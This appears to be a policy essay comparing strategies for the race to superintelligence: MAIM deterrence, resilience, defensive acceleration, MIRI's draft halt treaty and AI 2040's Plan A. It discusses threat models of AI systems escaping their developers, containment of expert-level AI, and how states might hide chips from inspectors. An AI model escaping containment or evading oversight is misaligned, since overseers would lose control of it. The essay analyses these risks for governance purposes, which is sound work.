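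Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy its project. So it may as well try to finish. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values dominance at 100 and the resources needed to try at 5. It will try whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of success. Sabotage that only delays the project would leave the chance well above that.

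Leaders often refuse gambles with good average returns, so the threat might still deter a cautious government. The penalty for trying could also be far more than 5 if it included war. But to raise the penalty that far, a rival would have to threaten things other than the AI project, and MIRI considers such threats much more likely to escalate uncontrollably. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is useful even against a state that will not give up. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended.

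Sabotage might come too late to stop a rival. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which leaves time to act. Even so, governments would spend much of that time noticing the change, agreeing on what it meant and working up the escalation ladder. If the leader builds superintelligence first, it may be able to block the attack. A worried government therefore has a reason to skip the lower rungs, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

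To solve this, MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which inspectors could check for more easily. The world would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI that MAIM is meant to preserve.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage unbelievable. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They also fear that the two governments would watch each other with near-paranoia, each ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

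Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would at least make them more manageable. This is a good answer if governments already believe that superintelligence would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. If they do not, a public doctrine of sabotage could help persuade them, and could turn a commercial competition into a military one.

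### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The case for sabotage is much weaker if the state that loses the race can still defend itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on how much AGI would change.

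The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to neutralize nearly all of its weapons at once, with a plan it could not test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The sensors and interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagined would also have to work the first time. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

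If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has less need to sabotage a rival in order to survive. His argument does not cover the other fear behind MAIM, that a superintelligence could escape from its makers. Missiles cannot deter an escaped superintelligence, so a government that takes this danger seriously would still want to stop a reckless project.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its missiles may attack.

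Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to superintelligence, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed itself makes companies and governments careless about safety. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report support Brundage on one point, because competition reduced the openness that Kreps's argument needs.

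### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, has proposed a replacement. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine.

He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries need testing and factories take years to build, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. The more likely danger is separate but serious incidents, such as a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, an attack on a power grid or an AI system escaping control. Bombing Chinese data centres would not prevent most of these.

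His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons.
- The United States gathers as much intelligence as it can on foreign AI and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
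- It prepares the whole of society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection for infrastructure. Data centres get stronger defences too, and some of them are hidden or dispersed.

Mazarr considers the last element the most important because an attacker has little reason to begin if it cannot destroy its rival's AI industry and can expect retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States focus on surviving whatever happens during the race, rather than on winning or slowing it. A RAND analysis from July 2026 adds that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption.

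Most of these preparations would be worth making whichever forecast proves correct. The promised stability is less certain, because it depends on gradual progress. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold would change the situation, and an intelligence explosion would be one. If superintelligence is one or two years away, as Greenblatt thinks, there is little time to rebuild a country's infrastructure, though some defences could be ready sooner.

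Hiding data centres also conflicts with reassuring a rival. If the United States dispersed and fortified its sites, Beijing could conclude that it was preparing to race without interference. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy that would look almost the same from outside, in which the United States protects and conceals its AI projects, threatens massive retaliation and keeps open the option of winning. Mazarr's version would need enough inspection for Beijing to tell the two apart, but he says much less about inspection than about resilience.

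### Giving many states the power to stop

MAIM as first proposed is mainly a contest between the United States and China. A multi-sovereign version would spread the power to halt development more widely. An international organisation would gather most of the compute used for the strongest AI into a few secure sites and coordinate research there. It could shut down a dangerous project by cutting off access. Member states could also shut one down, through shared off switches or, in an extreme case, by acting alone. If the organisation tried to seize power, its members could stop it.

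This would make cheating easier to detect, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and members could count them as they left the factory. It is also meant to address a gap in ordinary MAIM, which is that two countries with equally capable AI might still compete to automate their industries and armies, each afraid that the other would use its systems more aggressively. Supporters think Britain, France and the European Union could start the coalition without waiting for the leading powers, and announce early what kinds of project they would act against.

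The leading powers have a less obvious reason to join, because they would have to hand over their most valuable technology, and any member with an off switch could use it to extract concessions. AI 2040's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a slow path, includes the threat of sabotage in a treaty by providing for the mutual destruction of compute.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, favour narrower controls. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so an inspector who can check one will usually learn secrets about the other, and governments will refuse inspection. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military systems to carry distinct hardware or verifiable marks. Companies might join for access to government contracts and profitable markets. The cartel could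 make it safer to inspect military AI, but it would do little about a commercial lab that was automating its own research.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make attacks fail without putting anyone in charge of preventing them. His November 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* set out defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in which societies would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include air filters and early detection of epidemics, software that engineers can prove free of certain faults, and tools that help people judge what they read online. He compares the result to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent among larger powers.

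If enough of these defences worked, a country with better AI could not easily turn its lead into conquest, so others would have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. Mazarr relies on governments to build resilience, whereas Buterin prefers protections that individuals and small communities can run themselves, because he distrusts any central body with the power to police everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours attackers. A new virus can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. Buterin could reply that this is why defence needs the extra effort. But defenders have to get their technology into hospitals, utilities and homes, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow, while an attack needs only one group that can use the technology. It is also unclear which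 defences would hold against a superintelligence looking for a way around them.

Buterin accepted part of this in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He wrote that speeding up defence may not be enough if superintelligence might be only a few years away. He suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI computers would need weekly permission from several international bodies, which would cover all the machines or none, so that no country could exempt its own.

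## Halting: a treaty against building superintelligence for now

Buterin wants a way to cut the world's compute for a year or two, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, want a moratorium that could last for decades. They believe nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so governments should stop everyone from building one until somebody does. In November 2025 they published the full text of a proposed treaty, with numerical limits, inspectors and, as a last resort, military strikes.

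### Four futures and an off switch

Six months before the treaty, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments might keep leaving the companies mostly alone, which the paper calls "light touch". The United States might run a national project like Aschenbrenner's. The great powers might hold each other back by threatening sabotage, much as under MAIM. Or the world might build an "off switch" for AI and eventually use it to halt the most advanced work. The table gives the paper's ratings of four risks in each future.

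| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Only the halt seems acceptable to Barnett and Scher. Their ratings are their own judgements and depend heavily on the belief that alignment is hard. They assume that a superintelligence built in a race would probably be misaligned, so it would hardly matter whether the United States or China won. Someone who expects alignment to go well would give the national project a lower risk rating for loss of control, but might not change its ratings for war and lock-in.

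The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher accept that too few people want a halt today, so they mainly ask governments to build the switch now and decide later whether to use it. They hope this will appeal to people who doubt that AI will escape control but worry about terrorists using it.

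If governments did use the switch, they might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow while they set up a more durable moratorium. That moratorium would last as long as researchers needed, which Barnett and Scher say could be years, decades or even centuries. They think the field does not yet have even a theoretical plan for solving the known safety problems.

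### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but other countries did not, one of those would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world.

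The treaty's main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty also limits how many chips anyone may keep together without supervision, measured against Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
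| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but below these limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only in a declared, monitored site |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the main limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set a low compute limit to leave a margin for error.

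People could still use existing models, because many are free to download and nobody could recall them. Developers could also build AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars or discovering drugs, sometimes with permission to exceed the limits. For training runs that need approval, a developer would open its code and data to review. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.

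The limits on training and on chips reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running continuously, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hundred thousand could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so inspectors would go to the largest data centres first.

### Counting the chips

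Governments can count AI chips because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them until they are installed in a monitored data centre.

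The authorities would also have to find existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. For smaller sites, the authorities would examine sales records, question technicians and protect whistleblowers. Under the proposed schedule, they would find every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest clusters covered could take two years, although the treaty allows only 120 days. Since most chips are in a few large sites, most of the world's AI computing power would be under supervision long before the search ended.

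Inspectors would then check how owners use the chips. Training with current methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. If inspectors allowed only slow cables between the chips, the owner could run existing models but could not easily train new ones. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to check the declarations. Because they would be inside the data centre, this deals with part of Arnold's objection to MAIM, that satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing.

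Some chips would probably escape the treaty's controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also has a growing chip industry. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist inspection of their computers. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are hard to find, and a government could help hide a secret project. Someone who gathered even 100,000 of the smuggled chips in one place could exceed the treaty's main limit in an afternoon, though a site that size would be conspicuous.

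### Algorithms and the ban on research

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. As researchers have found better algorithms, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, in five years sixteen H100s could do in three days what now takes them two years. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

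For this reason the treaty would ban some research as well as training. The banned research would include work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train one model across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to make chips. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

To enforce the ban, the United States and China would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, by one estimate, and perhaps only a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre set up in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills.

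The ban would be easiest to enforce against large companies. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. If small models became more capable, the officials running the treaty could lower the limits, but doing so repeatedly would eventually mean policing home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

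Even an imperfectly enforced ban could achieve a lot. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years. If the ban cut the yearly improvement to, say, 1.2 times, the ten-year gain would be only about sixfold. Barnett and Scher give some reasons to expect a slowdown, since new ideas may get harder to find and people working in secret would have few chips for experiments.

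AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues assumed that, as of August 2025, running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. If a treaty let everyone keep their current models, anyone trying to evade it would now have capable research assistants. Scher and colleagues foresaw that once AI could automate much of AI development, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive and might become impossible. People still supply the key steps in AI research, so the draft may not be obsolete. But a government adopting it today would have to monitor the strongest models closely or switch them off.

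### Enforcement

If a country suspected cheating, it could request an inspection, and the site would have to open within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the request unanimously. Since its first members would be the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This looks like a serious weakness in the draft, although a refusal would itself be a warning, and each country would keep using its own spies and satellites.

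Members would respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" to stop the project, such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing data centres. The attacker would have to announce its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that never joined.

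The treaty therefore keeps the threats that MAIM relies on, but ties them to limits that inspectors can measure and that apply well before anyone is close to superintelligence. This makes an attack by mistake less likely, though bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would not be much safer, and a country that promised not to retaliate may do so anyway once it is attacked.

A country could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

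### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch a possible path that starts with the United States and China making a joint declaration and collecting information about chips. The two countries then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods on each other before the treaty takes effect. During the halt, researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In the final stage, the world builds superintelligence using the solutions found during the halt.

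The conditions for ending the halt are open to negotiation. They might include a community of alignment researchers that had been solving problems for years, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. Any further development might then take place in one cautious project under global supervision. Leaders could add their own conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

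This is a demanding test because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems they are not allowed to build. They could test them on weaker models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable ones. The world would eventually have to accept evidence short of proof.

### Aguirre's powerful tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to stop at about the same point, but for a broader reason. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the most capable people in autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing them well). He thinks a system with all three would replace people instead of helping them. Even if researchers solved alignment, he argues, a few giant companies could absorb most of the economy, and rivals might go to war over the technology.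 He argues that control would eventually pass to the AI systems.

He would develop "Tool AI" instead. Such a system could be extremely capable at medicine, for example, or help people with a wide range of work under close supervision, as long as it did not combine all three properties at a dangerous level. He proposes four measures to keep developers on this path:

- Developers measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
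- Governments set hard caps on both, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers who combine the three properties are liable for any harm, even if they were not careless, while makers of safer tools get legal protection.
- The riskiest systems need the strongest guarantees of safety before anyone builds or releases them.

Aguirre's plan is easier to start than MIRI's because a single country could begin with oversight and liability while it negotiated the rest. His cap on running AI would also address the systems that MIRI's draft would leave alone. The plan gives people more to look forward to as well, since tools could keep improving.

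Aguirre's boundary is harder to police, however. An inspector can count FLOP, but autonomy comes in degrees, and a developer can often add it to a finished model by connecting the model to other software. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether Claude is still a tool when it does research at Anthropic under human supervision. Caps low enough to settle such arguments would probably also stop some of the useful tools he wants.

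### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. The world would give up the useful abilities of more advanced AI. AI companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would surrender its technological lead, which both Aschenbrenner and Amodei consider essential to the country's safety.

Inspections could leak secrets. A developer that wanted approval for a training run would have to show officials all its code and data, and the officials would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. The draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember what they saw.

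The treaty could also help authoritarian governments by giving them a reason to gather computers in a few places and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would gain the new powers immediately to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

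### Whether it would hold

The most common objection is that the treaty would collapse, or that nobody would sign it. Scher and colleagues agree that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign in mid-2025. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far higher than the risks that governments accept from nuclear power stations. There is public support for a ban. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they note that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it.

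A signed treaty could still fail. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. The world survived those failures, but MIRI's researchers think it would not survive a single misaligned superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they used as a model.

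Leaving the chips in place makes a sudden breach easier. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country that broke the treaty might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspectors to notice a breach in time. They mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission.

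These measures would make it hard for a country to cheat on a large scale in the early years, when inspectors know where most of the chips are and dangerous training still needs thousands of them. For that period, they address Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret crash programme fairly well. The treaty would become less reliable as algorithms leaked and hidden chips accumulated. It therefore looks better suited to gaining five or ten years than the several decades that, according to the proposal, alignment may need.

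### Lives lost to delay, and a halt without end

Some people whom superintelligence might have cured would also die because of a halt. MIRI's draft permits AI for medicine and drug discovery, and Aguirre argues that tools of this kind can deliver the benefits people want without AGI. Such tools would probably save many lives. But we can only guess whether they would do as much as superintelligence could, and scientists would have to work without better general-purpose models during the halt.

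For people now alive, whether a long halt is worthwhile depends mainly on the size of the risk. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a halt would remove most of that danger, many people would accept a long wait. If the chance is 0.1%, a halt of several decades is much harder to defend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Other proposals would delay superintelligence less. Bostrom favours moving fast and pausing late, and AI 2040's Plan A would slow development without stopping it.

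People who care most about the distant future can accept a delay of decades, but a permanent halt might deprive humanity of much of that future. Neither MIRI nor Aguirre wants a permanent ban. Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide whether to proceed, once it had the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

Keeping the draft treaty's halt in place would nevertheless be easier than ending it. The treaty has no expiry date. Its members would review it every three years, but they could relax it only if the United States and China both agreed. Officials would also have a reason not to end the halt, since people would blame them for allowing a disaster but few would blame them for cures that nobody had discovered. Companies and patients would press to end it, and a government might decide that a rival's secret project was more dangerous than resuming its own. But if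 its partner on the Council refused to end the halt, that government could resume only by leaving the treaty, which would mean giving up its chips and risking an attack.

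## AI 2040's Plan A: a slow, open path agreed by the United States and China

MIRI's treaty would stop work on more capable general AI until somebody knows how to align a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios, would rather keep development going at a pace that the United States and China set together. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how this might happen in a scenario called Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing, and their agreement delays it until 2040.

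The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Their organisation's previous scenario, AI 2027, ended either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, explains its ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In Plan A, the American government makes only good decisions, because the scenario is meant to show where good decisions would lead. Every other government follows its own interests and tries to cheat when cheating would benefit it.

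### From a stopgap deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026, except that AI companies grow richer and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The new president wants to slow AI development but fears that China would then pull ahead, so he or she proposes rules for both countries. China accepts partly because it shares the American worries and partly because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity.

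The first agreement, in 2029, is rough. Each country declares its AI chips, and the whole world stops training new models for about six months while engineers set up the inspection system. People can keep using existing models because engineers quickly refit the data centres so they can run finished models but cannot do large training runs.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo says governments could start today, without any new equipment, by sending people to touch the chips and confirm that they are cold and switched off. This would be very expensive because nobody could use the chips. He thinks a crash programme to build monitored data centres would take six to 18 months.

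The two countries then register their chips, using much the same methods as MIRI's treaty. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments move these chips and new ones to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side can send auditors to examine the other's work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

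Other countries join over the next year or two, in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. The enlarged group is called the Consortium. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can see what it allows and complain. Kokotajlo says the misunderstanding that frustrates him most is the claim that the Consortium is a world regulator.

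Training resumes at the start of the 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell the models, but both countries limit how capable a model may be, and they raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts. Until researchers can show that such systems are fully aligned, safety depends on containment, which means keeping them inside guarded data centres and watching what they do.

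AI 2040 justifies this stopping point by arguing that AI at that level would be weak enough for people to control, but strong enough to transform the economy and do most of the remaining safety research. Researchers first try to make the systems honest enough to trust with that research, and then assign enormous numbers of them to it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. But a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion years of work in each calendar year, and he finds it plausible that they could solve it in a few years. Ideally, they would replace today's AI with a new design that allows mathematical proofs about its behaviour.

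Around 2040, people hand the AI systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason, an aligned AI refuses. This does not require superintelligence. Aligning a superintelligence is harder, but in the story the systems do it almost at once, and superintelligence arrives the same year. Alexander says the quick pace is only to keep the story moving, and that if the systems asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

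The handover is the least developed part of the plan. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, observes that the authors seem careful never to say the handover would be wise. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, one of the authors agreed that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan relies on the hope that many people will make progress on the problem by working with human-level systems for years in the 2030s. That may happen, but it gives nobody a method to test now.

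### The four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the agreement to four principles:

- Buy time. Nobody may start an intelligence explosion.
- Total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Broad diffusion. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that none of them has an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles.
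- Reversibility. If the agreement collapses, governments destroy the data centres that companies built under it.

The plan relies more on transparency than on inspection. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes transparency as the main way the countries decide what to regulate. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but he disagreed. If auditors come once a month, a company has a month to cheat between visits. A handful of officials may also fail to recognise a dangerous experiment that the company describes as harmless alignment research. If the data centre's logs appear on a public website as the work happens, academics, foreign governments and rival companies can read them too, and the rivals have good reason to look for faults.

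Publication also makes it harder to abuse power. A company or a president could secretly train a chatbot to favour one political candidate, and the bias might be too slight for users to notice. If everyone can see which values a developer is training into a model, people can object or stop using it. Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

Reversibility deals with a danger that the agreement itself creates. Companies would keep building data centres while the limits restricted how they used them. Kokotajlo imagines a company that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029. If the deal broke down in 2033, the same company would have far more chips and might need only a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, and four years at that rate would multiply it more than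 a hundredfold.

AI 2040 therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It suggests using two methods together. Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless China keeps sending them a code, and Chinese chips to depend on the United States in the same way. Each country could also build its new data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the rival's troops could seize the buildings, and the staff would probably wreck the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

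A government that broke the agreement would then lose the machines it needed to gain from the breach, and could destroy its rival's machines in return. Both would be left with roughly the chips they had before the deal. Kokotajlo hopes that code switches and seizures abroad, unlike the missile strikes that MAIM might require, would cost a great deal of money but kill few people. He admits that they could still lead to a world war.

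### Why the authors fear going too slowly

Plan A moves as fast as seems safe, because AI 2040 does not expect the agreement to last. Arms control treaties tend to weaken over time. The American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but both countries stopped fully applying them in 2023, and the limits expired in 2026. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the United States and China did little for 50 years, they would probably end up back in a race, having gained nothing from the delay.

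Hidden chips are another reason not to halt AI development completely. AI 2040 assumes that China hides all of the missing 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The declared data centres would start with over 60 times as many chips, and by the scenario's calculations the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The declared projects have to finish before then. They can also speed up if they suspect that a secret project is gaining on them, which they couldn't do under a complete halt.

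Kokotajlo also responds to people who think a small secret project could succeed much sooner. He argues that if someone could build superintelligence in two years with 1% of the world's chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the rest, so anyone who believes this should be even more frightened of the present race. This is a good answer to the claim that cheating makes any agreement worse than none, though it doesn't make the agreement itself safer.

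The last reason also limits how long MIRI's treaty could work, because as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training will need fewer machines, which are easier to hide. Governments could easily slow these improvements for a while, but Alexander thinks stopping them might take authoritarian measures. He also points out, as the scenario does not, that the longer people wait for advanced AI, the longer they must go without its help against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. He thinks this is a reason to limit the delay to decades at most.

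These reasons conflict with another feature of the plan. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the countries may extend the pause for as long as they need. But AI 2040's reasoning implies that by then the treaty will be getting weaker and any hidden project will be closer to succeeding. Plan A works best if alignment takes about ten years with the help of expert-level AI. If it takes 40, the countries will have to maintain an agreement that its designers expected to fail.

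### Growth, jobs and the citizen's dividend

People would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo expects people to be rich and bewildered. AI systems and robots make most goods very cheaply, while political parties and ideologies fall apart and new ones replace them.

Since most people can no longer live on wages, the American government pays a citizen's dividend, which begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Paying $1.6 million to each of some 340 million Americans would cost more than $500 trillion a year, over four times what the whole world produces now. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold.

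Alexander explains that the government ties the dividend to the supply of compute, which grows very fast, and that the sums are adjusted for extreme falls in other prices. This makes it hard to tell what a household could buy. A footnote in the scenario gives a more cautious measure, with the world economy and the average person's real wealth both growing about 200-fold during the 2030s.

The government later extends the dividend to people abroad, but pays them less than Americans. Kokotajlo says this is a guess about what politicians would do. He would give foreigners more and eventually pay everyone the same.

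Growth this fast could restart the arms race even if nobody cheated. Suppose the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, and the American one grows by 150% a year while the Chinese one grows by 100%. After ten years the American economy would be about nine times as large ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and the United States could easily overwhelm China. To prevent this, the countries use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. They also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that everyone can inspect, partly to stop people from using new medical technology to make weapons.

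Limiting economic growth is a much bigger demand than inspecting data centres. Each government would have to hold back its economy as much as its rivals did, year after year, while voters and companies could see how much more they might have. A dispute over growth limits might not end the agreement on AI research, but it would be hard to keep the two issues separate.

### Whether anyone would agree to it

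Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it. Alexander accepts the logic. He writes that if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

A reader of Mowshowitz's survey made nearly the opposite complaint, that superintelligence will arrive within a few years of millions of AI systems matching top experts, whatever the plan's schedule. The likely reply is that the plan's limits exist to prevent this. That is convincing as long as the systems work only on research that the countries have approved, which again depends on enforcement.

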